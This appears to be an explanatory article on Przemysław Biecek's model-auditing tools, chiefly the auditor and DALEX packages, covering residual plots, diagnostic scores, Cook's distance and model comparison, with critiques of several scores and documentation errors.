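# Przemysław Biecek's model auditing tools and residual-based validation of predictive models

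## What a model audit is and where Biecek places it in a model's life

Przemysław Biecek is a Polish mathematician and computer scientist who develops methods and open-source software for examining predictive models. He directs the Centre for Credible AI, a research unit that Warsaw University of Technology opened on 1 June 2025, and is a professor both there and at the University of Warsaw. Users have downloaded his best-known software, the model-analysis toolkit DALEX, more than two million times, according to Baran's award notice, *Prof. dr hab. inż. Przemysław Biecek i prof. dr hab. Agnieszka Szuster-Ciesielska* (2026). The Foundation for Polish Science gave Biecek the award in November 2026 for popularising sound data analysis and debunking myths about AI. He and his colleague Alicja Gosiewska also wrote auditor, a package for the statistical language R that checks a model by examining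 its errors.

### Predictions, residuals and held-out data

A predictive model is a function f that uses known facts about a case, the input variables x, to predict an unknown value. The prediction is ŷ = f(x). For example, a model might predict a flat's price per square metre from its floor area, district and year of construction. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted one, r = y − ŷ. If the model predicts 5,000 euros per square metre and the flat sells for 5,200, the residual is +200. A positive residual means the prediction was too low.

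Flexible models can come close to memorising the cases they learn from, so small residuals on those cases prove little. Auditors therefore prefer held-out data, which the developers did not use to fit the model. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) ranks tests by the data they use. Testing on the training data ranks near the bottom. Randomly splitting one data set into training and test parts ranks higher, but it assumes that the model will be used in conditions like those it learned from. Data from a later period or another region test that assumption, and bank audit teams use them for large credit-scoring models. At the top of the scale, the tester searches for inputs that make the model fail, as an adversary would.

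Computing a residual requires only the observed value y and the prediction ŷ, not knowledge of how the model f works internally. Residual checks are therefore largely model-agnostic, so the same check works on a regression with five coefficients and on a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees.

### Anscombe's quartet and the three objectives

Analysts usually summarize the residuals with one number, such as the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared residual. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe built four small data sets that show how much such a number can leave out. Each has eleven points, and the means, variances and correlation of the two variables are nearly the same in all four. In all four, least squares gives the line y = 3 + 0.5x, which accounts for 67% of the variance and has an RMSE of about 1.12.

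The four data sets look very different when plotted. In the first, the points scatter loosely around the line and the residuals show no pattern, as one would hope. The second follows a smooth curve, so a straight line is the wrong shape, and the residuals are negative at both ends and positive in the middle. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a different, flatter line, but an outlier with a residual of about 3.2 pulls the fitted line towards it. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, and the eleventh, far to the right, determines the slope on its own. The line passes through that point, so its residual is zero, and someone who looked only for large residuals would miss it.

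Gosiewska and Biecek use the quartet to motivate auditor, and they give an audit three objectives. It should describe performance more fully than a single score does. It should identify outliers, abnormal observations and influential observations, whose removal would change the model considerably, as with Anscombe's eleventh point. It should also use the distribution of the residuals to look for bias (predictions that are systematically too high or too low), heteroscedasticity (error variance that changes with the prediction or an input variable) and autocorrelation (correlation between residuals that are adjacent in a chosen order, such as time).

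Statisticians had been diagnosing linear models this way for decades. Gosiewska and Biecek complained that people treated complex machine-learning models as if they made no assumptions, and therefore skipped the diagnosis. Their package supplies plots and scores for any model that returns a number.

### The Model Development Process

In *Model Development Process*, Biecek (2019) uses a grid to show when to run these checks. He adapted it from the Rational Unified Process, a method for organising software projects. The columns are four successive phases of a model's life, and the rows are five tasks that come up in every phase, though the emphasis on each varies.

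In the first phase, problem formulation, the team decides what it wants to improve, selects the data and performance measures, and writes down a "definition of done". In crisp modelling, the team builds quick prototypes, mainly to check whether that definition matches what the client wants. In fine tuning, it builds many models and picks the best by the chosen measure. Biecek assumes that every model will one day be out of date, so the maintaining and decommissioning phase includes periodic health checks of the model in use, updates and eventual withdrawal.

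The five tasks are data preparation, data understanding, model assembly, model audit and model delivery. Biecek defines the audit as the activities needed for monitoring a model's performance, fairness and stability, and he divides it into three parts:

- Data validation: has the structure of the data changed, or the distributions of the variables, or the relations among them?
- Model validation: does performance differ between the training, test and validation data, or drop on a new batch? Is there a problem with fairness?
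- Model benchmarking: how good is the model in comparison with others?

The relative importance of these parts would change over a model's life. For a model that predicts loan defaults, benchmarking matters most during fine tuning, when there may be dozens of candidates to rank. After two years of use, there are no candidates left to compare, and the main concern is that applicants may no longer resemble the people in the training data.

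This covers more than auditor does. The package's three objectives do not include fairness, and residuals cannot reveal a change in the inputs until the true outcomes are known. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020), a framework that Biecek co-wrote, uses data in which the outcome is whether a customer fell more than 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. A bank with such a model could check the distribution of new applicants at once but would wait up to two years for a full set of residuals. In another respect the 2019 process is narrower than the package, because Biecek lists changes in performance among the things to check but not the shape of the errors, which is what auditor specialises in.

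The older and better-known scheme is CRISP-DM, the cross-industry standard process for data mining, which five companies drew up in the 1990s. It has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. A team may return to an earlier phase or repeat the whole cycle, but evaluation comes once in each pass, between modelling and deployment. Biecek finds the usual talk of iteration confusing. He points out that the work changes from round to round, rather than repeating the same steps until the result settles, because the team has made decisions and ruled out some options along the way. This is why his grid makes audit a row rather than a column.

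Part of the difference is only in how the two processes are drawn, since a CRISP-DM team that repeats the cycle often enough will evaluate as often as Biecek could want. The difference matters more after release. A CRISP-DM team finishes its evaluation before it deploys the model and has to start a new cycle to evaluate it again, whereas in Biecek's scheme the audit continues for as long as the model is in use. Biecek proposes the scheme but reports no trial of it, so it is unknown whether teams that follow it catch more failures.

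Biecek's definition of an audit does not require the auditor to be independent of the developers, although anyone who knows the word from accounting will expect that. In the 2019 process, an audit is an activity that developers can carry out on their own model. In the credit-scoring framework, Bücker and colleagues treat the auditor as a separate person, inside or outside the bank, who starts work after the developers have created the model and may return periodically.

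### Is an audit separate from an explanation?

In this field, an explanation describes how input variables lead to a model's predictions, such as which variables matter most overall or why the model turned down a particular applicant. Biecek does not mention explanation when he defines the audit task, and there is a decent case for keeping the two apart, because a residual compares a prediction with the truth regardless of how the model arrived at that prediction.

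In *Toward Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Patrick Hall (2019), then at the software company H2O.ai, shows the residuals of a model whose most important input is a variable named PAY_0. In a widely used public data set on credit-card customers, that is the name of the latest repayment status, so the model presumably predicts default. The residuals form a problematic pattern along PAY_0. Hall concludes that the model over-emphasises this variable and writes, "While this model is explainable, it's probably not trustworthy." If a model treats a recent late payment as near-proof of default, then all the customers who paid late and recovered will have large residuals with the same sign. Biecek knew Hall's work. He reproduced one of Hall's diagrams in the process paper and thanked him for comments.

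So an explanation does not show that a model is sound. But Hall's example is a poor argument for auditing without explanations, because his diagnosis depends on knowing that PAY_0 was the most important variable, which he could not have learned from a residual plot alone.

Biecek and his group have never separated auditing from explanation in their software. They gather their packages under the name DrWhy.AI, which is organized around the Model Development Process, and class auditor among the "model agnostic explainers", next to packages that measure the importance of variables. When they sort tools by task, they list the explanation packages DALEX and iml under model audit, together with auditor, and the tools for explaining single predictions under model delivery. This makes some sense, because developers want to understand a whole model before they release it, while a single prediction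 tends to need explaining later, when a client or customer asks about it. But the sorting is too loose to be read as a theory. The package drifter, which detects changes in data and in the relations between variables, is also listed under delivery, even though Biecek's data validation has the same purpose and belongs to the audit.

Convenience may explain much of the overlap between auditing and explaining models. DALEX has a function that wraps a model, a data set and the true outcomes in one explainer object, and auditor can start from the same object. One command then produces a residual plot, and another ranks the variables. In *dalex* (2020), a paper on the Python version, Baniecki, Kretowicz, Biecek and colleagues even count residual diagnostics among the package's explanations. In the *Model Development* chapter of their textbook, Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski more carefully distinguish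 exploring data, explaining predictions and examining performance, then recommend the book's methods for data understanding, model assembly and model audit.

Bücker and colleagues suggest a more useful way to combine residuals and explanations during development. The observations with the largest residuals show where the model goes wrong, and explaining the model's predictions for them can help identify the factors that may have caused the errors.

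### Biecek's later view

By 2024 Biecek was arguing that explanations exist in large part for the people who check models. In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divide research on explainable AI (XAI) into two cultures. BLUE XAI serves the people who use a model or live with its decisions, such as bank customers and patients, and aims for simple explanations that help them accept or challenge a decision. RED XAI serves the expert who "trains, audits, debugs, and verifies or improves the AI system". The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weak points. A RED explanation should be faithful to the model and lead to some action, but it does not have to be easy to read.

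Biecek and Samek think that researchers have neglected the red side, and they cite recent survey articles, most of which focus on trust, ethics and lay users. They also argue that transparency does not make a model correct or unbiased, and Hall's example supports this.

Explanations are most clearly useful in an audit when the residuals look fine. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek recall an image classifier that correctly recognised horses by relying on a copyright tag found on many of the horse photographs. Such a model would make few errors on held-out photographs from the same collection, so a residual plot would show little. A method that marks which part of the picture drove the prediction immediately reveals the reliance on the tag. Held-out data from a different source might reveal it too, if somebody thought to collect photographs without the tag.

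In Biecek's later view, explanation has therefore become a way to audit models, though it has not replaced measuring errors. The 2025 paper proposes a discipline for studying trained models with four pillars: verification (does the model work?), explanation (how does it work?), control, and the interface with users. It places tests on held-out data under verification and the heading "Auditing and Red Teaming" under explanation. The examples under that heading are searches for failures, such as one that found AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to be overconfident about proteins that lack evolutionary relatives. The term "audit" is not yet used consistently, since the paper discusses the banks' audit teams under verification.

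Biecek's Centre for Credible AI has also committed to developing methods for both verifying and explaining models between 2025 and 2029, along with standards and best practices for auditing them. In Science in Poland's *AI ‘hacks our thinking system' to appear correct, warns expert* (2025), an interview on the discrimination that models learn from historical data, Biecek argued that people can calibrate AI systems only if they understand how the systems work. It is hard to tell how far his view has changed. The credit-scoring framework already paired large residuals with explanations in 2020, and the later papers may just spell out an assumption that had been built into his software all along.

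Unlike residuals, which are computed by subtraction, many explanations used in audits are approximations, and people can tamper with them. Biecek and Samek cite, among other cases, an experiment by Hubert Baniecki and Biecek on a classifier that explains its answers by showing similar prototype images. After subtle changes to the input, it showed prototypes of cars to explain its answer for a picture of a bird. Biecek and Samek also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists often misread the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident that their models were correct.

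## Auditing a single model through its residuals

An audit with the auditor package takes three steps. The analyst first creates an explainer object with DALEX's explain() function. Then model_residual() makes a table with one row per observation, containing the residual, the observed value, the prediction and the input variables. It also gives the standardised residual, which is the residual divided by the standard deviation of all the residuals. The last step is to plot this table or compute diagnostic scores, single numbers that each summarise one property of a model. The score functions take the explainer object directly. For a random forest `rf` and a held-out data set `test` with the outcome `price`, the R code might be:

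```
library(auditor)
ex  <- DALEX::explain(rf, data = test, y = test$price)
res <- model_residual(ex)
plot(res, type = "residual", variable = "_y_hat_")
score_dw(ex, variable = "_y_hat_")
```

The last two lines plot the residuals against the predictions, which the package calls `_y_hat_`, and compute a score for autocorrelation.

The R Journal article, *auditor* by Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), uses older function names. The package manual, *Model Audit* by Gosiewska, Biecek and colleagues, marks audit() as deprecated in favour of explain(). The old modelResiduals() and scoreDW() still exist but print a warning that recommends model_residual() and score_dw(). A longer preprint of the article, *auditor* by Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), uses both naming styles.

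### Which data to use

For most checks, the explainer should contain held-out data, because a model that has memorised its training cases would look perfect on them. A milder form of the problem affects least-squares models with an intercept. Their training residuals always average zero, so the training data cannot show whether their predictions are too high overall. In a random forest, each tree is usually trained on a random sample that contains about 63% of the cases. Any given training case has therefore been used to train most of the trees, and the forest's error on it tends to be too small.

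Gosiewska and Biecek nevertheless use the training data in their main worked example, and so does the package's tutorial, *Model residuals audit* (Gosiewska and Mikołajczyk, 2023). Anyone who copies this code will learn how closely the model fits its training data, which may be very different from how well it predicts new data.

Several score functions accept new data through a `data` argument. The code on the auditor documentation's *Durbin-Watson Score* page replaces the data, outcomes and predictions, but still computes the score from the old residuals. The Runs and Peak scores, explained below, have the same fault. The user therefore has to pass held-out data to `explain()` instead.

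The half-normal plot and Cook's distance are exceptions. Both involve refitting the model, so they need the training data.

### Three residual plots

The most common plot has the predictions on the horizontal axis and the residuals on the vertical one. For a sound model, the points scatter around zero, about equally widely at every level of the prediction. Departures from this suggest different problems:

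- A curve suggests that the model has missed a nonlinear relationship, as in Anscombe's second data set.
- An upward slope means that the high predictions are too low and the low ones too high, so the predictions lie too close to the average. A downward slope on held-out data means that they are too spread out, which is typical of overfitting.
- A funnel suggests heteroscedasticity.
- Separate bands suggest that the model lacks a variable, or an interaction between variables.
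- A few points far from the rest are outliers, which may be data errors or just rare cases. The argument `nlabel` labels the largest residuals.

The analyst can also plot residuals against an input variable. Gosiewska and Biecek did this with an artificial data set of 2,000 observations, in which the effect of X1 depends on X4. The outcome includes the term 5·X1·X4, and X4 is 0, 1 or 4, so this term adds 0, 5 or 20 for each unit of X1. A linear regression without an interaction fits the same X1 slope to every observation. When they plotted its residuals against X1, the points formed three groups, which they matched to the three values of X4. They knew what to look for because they had written the formula. With real data and dozens of variables, finding the right pair could take a long time.

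The residual density plot shows how the residuals are distributed, regardless of the prediction. A sound model's residuals usually have a single peak near zero. If the peak lies to one side, the model's typical prediction is too high or too low. A long tail on one side means the model makes some large errors in that direction. Two peaks suggest two groups that the model fails to distinguish, and the package can split the plot by a variable to look for them. Gosiewska and Biecek take a lack of residuals near zero as a likely sign of bias, which is true within each group, although the groups' errors may cancel out overall. Normality is an assumption of classical linear regression, so a random forest's residuals need not be normally distributed.

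The scale-location plot helps detect heteroscedasticity. Its vertical axis shows the square root of the absolute standardised residual, which removes the error's sign. For a sound model, a smoothed line through the points is flat. If the line rises with the prediction, errors are larger for high predictions, and a single margin of error would be too narrow for some cases and too wide for others. The plot can mislead if the model is biased. When predictions are too high at one end and too low at the other, the absolute residuals are large at both ends even if the variance is constant, so it is better to check the ordinary residual plot first.

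### Why not to plot residuals against observed values

By default, the functions for the residual plot and the scale-location plot put the observed values, not the predictions, on the horizontal axis. This produces a slope even when nothing is wrong with the model. In least squares, the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions on the training data. Since y = ŷ + r, the covariance of r and y is then equal to the variance of r, and their correlation is

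corr(r, y) = sd(r) / sd(y) = √(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for. With R² = 0.75 the correlation is 0.5, even if the model is exactly right. The most expensive flats in a data set include many that sold for more than their floor area and district would suggest, and these have positive residuals by definition.

The preprint describes `_y_hat_` as the actual response, but in the package's code `_y_hat_` is the prediction and `_y_` is the observed value. The manual describes an automatic check for a trend in the residuals "as a function of target variable (detection of bias)". Such a check would find a trend in almost any imperfect model.

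The artefact affects one of the package's standard examples. Gosiewska and Mikołajczyk fit a random forest that predicts how long fictional dragons live, plot its predictions against the observed lifespans, and conclude that it under-predicts the long ones. The preprint similarly describes a forest for flat prices as predicting too low for expensive flats and too high for cheap ones. But even a correct least-squares model with R² = 0.75 would make predictions that look pulled towards the average. For dragons that lived 400 years longer than average, it would predict lifespans only about 300 years above average.

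The conclusion may still be right. A forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a lifespan longer than any in that data, and its predictions for extreme cases tend to be too close to the average. Gosiewska and Mikołajczyk also find that the forest's residuals rise with its predictions, which the artefact cannot explain. But they used the training data, where partial memorisation has a similar effect. A dragon with an unusually long life raises its own prediction only part of the way to its actual lifespan, so a higher prediction occurs with a positive residual. Plotting residuals against predictions on held-out data would avoid both problems.

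### Scores that depend on the order of the data

The Durbin-Watson score measures autocorrelation between neighbouring residuals:

DW = Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)² / Σ rᵢ²,

where the upper sum starts at the second residual and the lower sum at the first. The score lies between 0 and 4. A value near 2 means no autocorrelation, a low value means that neighbouring residuals tend to be similar, and a high value means that they tend to have opposite signs. It detects only linear correlation between immediate neighbours.

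The score depends heavily on the order of the residuals. Residuals of 2, 1, −1 and −2 have differences of −1, −2 and −1, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6. If the same residuals come in the order 2, −2, 1, −1, the score is 29/10 = 2.9. An analyst therefore has to sort the residuals by something that might place related errors next to each other, such as time, the prediction or an input variable.

The function documented on auditor's *Create Model Residuals Explanation* page leaves the rows in the order of the data, although the page calls the residuals sorted and Gosiewska and Biecek describe them as ordered by the predictions or by a variable. The score_dw() function sorts them only if the user names a variable. This is a common convention. The lmtest documentation's *Durbin-Watson Test* page describes another R package's version of the test, which also treats the data as already ordered by default.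 But by default, auditor's autocorrelation plot sorts the residuals by the predictions, so the plot and the score can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

For the dragon forest, Gosiewska and Mikołajczyk report a Durbin-Watson score of 1.95 without naming a variable to order the residuals by. If the rows of the file are in no particular order, even a bad model would be expected to score near 2, so the score gives no information about the trend they had just seen in the plots.

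The Runs score uses only the signs of the residuals. A run is an unbroken series of residuals with the same sign, and the score is

Z = (U − Ū) / s,

where U is the number of runs, Ū is the number expected in a random order and s is its standard deviation. For 2, 1, −1, −2 there are two runs where chance would give three on average, so Z is about −1.2. The other order has four runs and a score of +1.2. The preprint defines a run as a series of rising or falling values, but the code on the auditor documentation's *Runs Score* page counts signs, and the same page warns that the test "is not very strong". The dragon forest's score of −1.88 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.06, again in file order.

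The Peak score is meant to detect heteroscedasticity. It is the proportion of residuals that are at least as large, in absolute value, as every residual before them:

P = (1/n) · #{i : |rᵢ| ≥ |rⱼ| for all j < i}.

Gosiewska and Biecek write that the score is close to 1 if the residuals are heteroscedastic, but this is a poor guide because real heteroscedasticity produces scores far below 1. If the residuals are independent and identically distributed, the i-th one has a probability of 1/i of being the largest so far. The expected score is therefore (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, or roughly ln(n)/n, which is about 0.004 for 2,000 observations. The score reaches 1 only if no error is ever smaller than the one before it. If the errors in the second half of the 2,000 observations are typically ten times as large as those in the first half, the expected score is still less than 0.0075, because each half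 can contribute only about 7.5 peaks on average. An analyst looking for a score close to 1 would miss this change in the size of the errors.

The Peak score also depends on the order of the observations, and errors that shrink along that order do not raise it. The function has an argument for choosing a variable to sort by, but the code on the auditor documentation's *Peak Score* page never uses it. To check whether the errors grow with the prediction, the analyst therefore has to sort the data by the predictions before calling `explain()`. The scale-location plot is an easier way to check this and shows more.

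### The half-normal plot

For models with an explicit error distribution, the half-normal plot offers a stricter test. The software sorts the absolute residuals (or another diagnostic value) and plots them against the values one would expect from a half-normal distribution, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable. Normal residuals lie close to a straight line. Since many sound models do not have normal residuals, the plot also includes a simulated envelope:

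1. The software generates a new set of outcomes from the fitted model and its error distribution.
2. It fits the same type of model to these outcomes and sorts the absolute residuals.
3. It repeats this many times, 99 by default in auditor.
4. At each position in the sorted list, it marks the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated residuals.

The envelope shows what the residuals would look like if the model were true. If many of the observed residuals lie outside it, the model's assumptions do not match the data. A few usually fall outside anyway, because the envelope covers 95% at each position. In the auditor documentation's *Model fit audit*, a binomial regression fails this test because of overdispersion, which means the counts vary more than a binomial distribution allows.

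The plot works well for generalised linear models, for which the method was developed. A random forest has no error distribution of its own to simulate from, so the plot is less model-agnostic than the rest of the package.

Gosiewska and Biecek also turn the comparison into a score. For each observation, they count how many of the m simulated residuals are at least as large as the real one, then sum the absolute differences between these counts and m/2 over all n observations. The score ranges from 0 to nm/2, and they interpret a lower score as a better fit. But if the model is correct, each count is about equally likely to be any integer from 0 to m, so the expected score is about nm/4. A score far below that does not indicate a better model. The score also varies between calls because the simulations are random.

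### Influential observations and Cook's distance

Residual plots can miss influential observations, whose residuals may be small. Cook's distance measures influence directly. It compares the predictions of the original model with those of a model fitted without observation i:

Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (p·s²),

where ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction for observation j when i is left out, p is the number of predictors and s² is the mean squared error. In linear regression there is a shortcut that needs no refitting:

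Dᵢ = (rᵢ² / (p·s²)) · hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)².

Here hᵢ is the leverage, which is high for observations with unusual input values. The shortcut fails when the leverage is 1, as it is for the eleventh point in Anscombe's fourth data set. The residual there is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Refitting the model without this point does not help either, because the other ten points all have the same x and so do not determine a slope.

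For models other than linear and generalised linear ones, auditor refits the model once for every observation. If a model takes three seconds to fit, 2,000 observations take 100 minutes. In the auditor documentation, *Observation influence audit* shows the distances only for a linear model, because the calculation for others "may take a while". R must also be able to refit the model automatically. Two random forests fitted to identical data differ slightly by chance, and the code does not fix the random seed, so part of each distance for a random forest will be noise.

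The preprint's general formula for Cook's distance has n in the denominator where its linear formula has p. The code on the auditor documentation's *Score based on Cooks Distance* page uses p. The observations rank the same either way, but with 2,000 observations and four predictors, the general formula would give distances 500 times smaller. An analyst using a common rule of thumb, such as investigating any distance above 1, would then find nothing.

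The code also refits the model on whatever data the explainer contains. If these are held-out data, the code compares the original model with models trained on a different data set, and the result is meaningless. An analyst who wants both Cook's distances and residual plots on held-out data therefore needs two explainers.

### Local diagnostics

A model may predict well overall but badly for a particular kind of case. At the end of the preprint, Gosiewska and Biecek list as future work a "local audit", which would diagnose a model around one observation or a group of observations. DALEX now does this for single observations with predict_diagnostics(). *Local-diagnostics Plots*, a chapter from an online version of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, explains the two plots that function can draw.

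The local-fidelity plot compares the residuals of an observation's nearest neighbours with those of all other observations. By default, the function finds neighbours using Gower's measure, which averages the differences between two cases over all the input variables and handles both numbers and categories. Biecek and Burzykowski find that about 20 neighbours often work well. In one of their examples, a random forest's residuals are centred on zero overall but on about +500 among 25 similar flats, so the model underestimates the prices of such flats.

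The worked example uses a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gives Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling in first class, a survival probability of 0.246. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the residuals of his neighbours, the passengers most similar to him, with those of the other passengers. The test statistic D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.478, with p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

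According to the text, the test used 100 neighbours, but it almost certainly used 50. The book's code spells the argument `neighbours`, whereas DALEX's documentation spells it `neighbors`, so the function would ignore the setting and use its default of 50. The p-value confirms this. For 50 neighbours and the other 2,157 of the data set's 2,207 passengers, the standard approximation for D = 0.47767 gives p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the printed value. With 100 neighbours, p would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Both values are tiny, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion, but anyone who reuses the code will get 50 neighbours whatever number they set.

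It is less clear that the test reveals a problem with the model. The outcome is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a passenger with a predicted probability of 0.25 has a residual of either +0.75 or −0.25. Suppose the forest gave all of Henry's neighbours a probability of 0.25 and exactly a quarter survived. Their residuals would average zero, as they should. But the distribution of their residuals would still differ from that of the other passengers' residuals, because the other passengers' predicted probabilities vary widely, and the difference would be significant in a large enough sample. For a yes-or-no outcome, the neighbours' average residual is a better guide to local bias than this test.

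The local-stability plot shows how the predictions for an observation and its neighbours change as one input variable changes and the others stay fixed. If the curves lie close together, small differences between cases have little effect on the prediction. If they are parallel, the variable's effect does not depend on the other variables. The curves for age are fairly close for one passenger, Henry, which suggests a stable prediction, but far apart for another, Johnny D.

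The plot also marks the neighbours' residuals. Biecek and Burzykowski see more negative than positive residuals around Henry and suggest that the predictions there may be too high, although they read the local-fidelity plot as showing a slight shift in the opposite direction. The two plots may not conflict, because when the predicted probability of survival is about 0.25, roughly three quarters of the residuals should be negative even if the model is right.

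## Comparing models that score alike

Suppose two models each predict the prices of ten flats. Model A is 100 too high for five flats and 100 too low for the other five. Model B is 33.3 too high for nine flats and 300 too low for the tenth. Both have an average residual of zero and an RMSE of 100, so by the most common measure they are equally good. Their MAEs differ, at 100 for A and 60 for B, because the MAE gives no extra weight to B's one large error. Neither the RMSE nor the MAE shows how the errors are distributed, but the auditor package has several plots that do.

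### Plots of the size and direction of errors

The residual boxplot shows the distribution of the absolute residuals. The box spans the middle half of them, a line marks the median, and a red dot marks the RMSE. A's box is just a line at 100, and the dot is also at 100. B's box is just a line at 33.3, with the dot above it at 100 and a single point at 300. When the dot lies well above the box, a few large errors account for much of the RMSE.

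The regression error characteristic (REC) curve shows how often the predictions are close enough to be useful. For each tolerance ε, it gives the share of predictions that are off by no more than ε:

acc(ε) = #{i : |rᵢ| ≤ ε} / n.

At a tolerance of 50, A gets 0% and B gets 90%. At 100, A gets 100% and B still gets 90%. B reaches 100% only at 300. The curves cross, so the choice between the models depends on how large an error the user can accept.

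Gosiewska and Biecek interpret a REC curve that starts flat and then rises steeply as a sign of bias. Model A's curve has that shape, but its predictions are right on average. The curve depends only on the size of the residuals, not their sign, so it would look the same for a model whose predictions were always 100 too high.

Gosiewska and Biecek devised the two-sided ECDF plot, which keeps the signs of the residuals. (An ECDF, or empirical cumulative distribution function, gives the share of values up to each point.) One curve runs right from zero and adds up the share of observations with positive residuals, and another runs left and does the same for negative residuals. The heights at the two ends add up to 100%. For A, each curve jumps to 50% at a distance of 100 from zero. For B, the left curve jumps to 90% at −33.3 and the right one to 10% at +300, so B usually predicts slightly too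 high and occasionally much too low.

The RROC curve, a version of the receiver operating characteristic for regression, helps when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. It plots the total of the under-predictions against the total of the over-predictions for each constant that could be added to every prediction. If a seller must avoid prices that are too low, A is better. Adding 100 to all of its predictions removes every under-prediction and leaves over-predictions that total 1,000, while B's predictions must be raised by 300, which leaves 3,000. If prices that are too high are the greater problem, B is better. Lowering its predictions by 33.3 removes every over-prediction and leaves under-predictions that total 333, while A's must be lowered by 100, which leaves 1,000.

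Gosiewska and Biecek's formula for this curve uses the shift s to decide which errors to include, but then adds up the unshifted errors. That would put all the points on one straight line. Code for the curve should add up the shifted errors instead.

### The model ranking radar

The model ranking radar compares several models on several scores at once. Each axis represents a score, and each model's position on it is its inverted score:

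inverted score = (lowest score among the models) / (this model's score).

The best model on each axis scores 1 and lies farthest from the centre. The four default axes are the MAE, the mean squared error (MSE), the area over the REC curve and the area over the RROC curve, according to R Documentation's *Create Model Performance Explanation*.

These four scores give little more information than two would. In the REC plot, each observation lowers the curve by 1/n until the tolerance reaches |rᵢ|, so it adds a strip of height 1/n and width |rᵢ| to the area over the curve. These strips add up to the MAE. For model B, nine strips of width 33.3 and one of width 300, each 0.1 high, give 30 + 30 = 60. The area over the RROC curve equals the variance of the errors times n²/2. The MSE is the same variance plus the square of the average residual, so when the average residual is zero, the two scores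 differ only by the constant factor n²/2.

The tutorial *model performance audit* prints scores for a linear model of dragons' lifespans. The REC score is 33.30, close to the MAE of 33.35, and the small gap probably comes from the way the package approximates the area over the REC curve. The RROC score is 3.31 billion, about two million times the MSE of 1,656. This factor matches n²/2 for 2,000 dragons.

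For models A and B, the radar would use these values:

| Score | A | B | A, inverted | B, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Area over REC | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1 |
| MSE | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Area over RROC | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 | 1 |

B is at least as good as A on every axis, although its worst error is three times as large. Users can add their own scores, and Gosiewska and Biecek give the sum of the fourth powers of the errors as an example. On that axis, A would get 1 and B only 0.12.

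The inverted score works only if lower values are better. The package also accepts the Durbin-Watson score, which is ideally 2, so inverting it would make a model that scores 0.6 look better than one that scores 2. Accuracy has a similar problem, but the package offers a version that subtracts it from one.

A table beside the radar gives a "scaled" score, which is the score of a chosen reference model divided by each model's score. This exceeds 1 for every model that beats the reference, although Gosiewska and Biecek write that it always lies between 0 and 1. With A as the reference, B's scaled MAE is 100/60, or about 1.67.

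### The apartments data

Gosiewska and Biecek illustrate most of these plots with artificial data on the price per square metre of flats. According to R Documentation's *Apartments Data*, the data set copies the structure of a real one, but its values were generated to mimic the effect of Anscombe's quartet for complex models.

*Model Performance Measures*, an early draft chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook, reports a test RMSE of 283.09 for a linear regression and 282.95 for a random forest, and concludes that the forest performs better overall. That conclusion is hard to defend when the difference is 0.05%. In Gosiewska and Biecek's comparison of the same two types of model, the linear regression has the lower MSE. A forest's predictions vary somewhat with the random seed, so chance probably decides which model scores better.

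Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek (2020) propose Elo-based Predictive Power (EPP), a score for how consistently one model beats another, in *Interpretable Meta-Measure for Model Performance*. They train and test the models on many random splits of the data and treat each split as a match between every pair of models. They then fit scores whose differences give the log-odds of winning, much as Elo ratings do for chess players. A model that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of beating it on a random split, but EPP does not measure how large the wins are.

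The residuals of the two apartment models differ far more than their RMSEs. Most of the forest's residuals are small, but a few are very large, as with model B. The linear model's residuals form two groups, around −200 and +400, with almost none near zero. If two thirds of them were exactly −200 and the rest exactly +400, the average would be zero and the RMSE would be √80,000, or about 283. The gap between the groups therefore accounts for nearly all of the linear model's RMSE. This split suggests that the model lacks a yes-or-no variable or an interaction.

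In *DALEX Stories* (2018), a post on his blog SmarterPoland.pl, Biecek traces the problem to the year of construction. The forest relies on this variable, while the linear model makes little use of it because its relationship with price is not linear. The two groups of residuals therefore probably correspond to flats built in cheaper and more expensive periods. Biecek then built a new linear model that combined the strengths of the first two models, and its RMSE was much lower than theirs.

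Two more plots compare models directly. The model PCA plot uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce a table of residuals, with a row for each observation and a column for each model, to two dimensions. It shows observations as dots and models as arrows, and arrows that point in similar directions indicate similar errors. For the apartments, the dots form two groups. The linear model's arrow points across the gap between them, while the forest's runs along the groups, so the split is mainly in the linear model's errors. With only two models, a scatter plot of one model's residuals against the other's would show the same thing.

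The model correlation plot compares different models' predictions with each other and with the observed values. Gosiewska and Biecek see no serious problems in this plot for the apartments data, even though the linear model lacks an important variable. The predictions of any two reasonable models will correlate, because both follow the outcome. A constant error also does not change a correlation, so a model that priced every apartment 1,000 too high would look as good as the same model without that error.

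### Two planted outliers

In Gosiewska and Biecek's main worked example, different measures initially rank the models differently. The example uses the artificial data with the interaction between X1 and X4. They simulated 1,998 of the 2,000 rows from the formula and added two outliers by hand, with outcomes of 92 and 98. The formula gives about 10 and 18 for the same inputs, so both outcomes are about 80 too high. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector regression. The support vector regression ignores very small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size rather than the square of their size.

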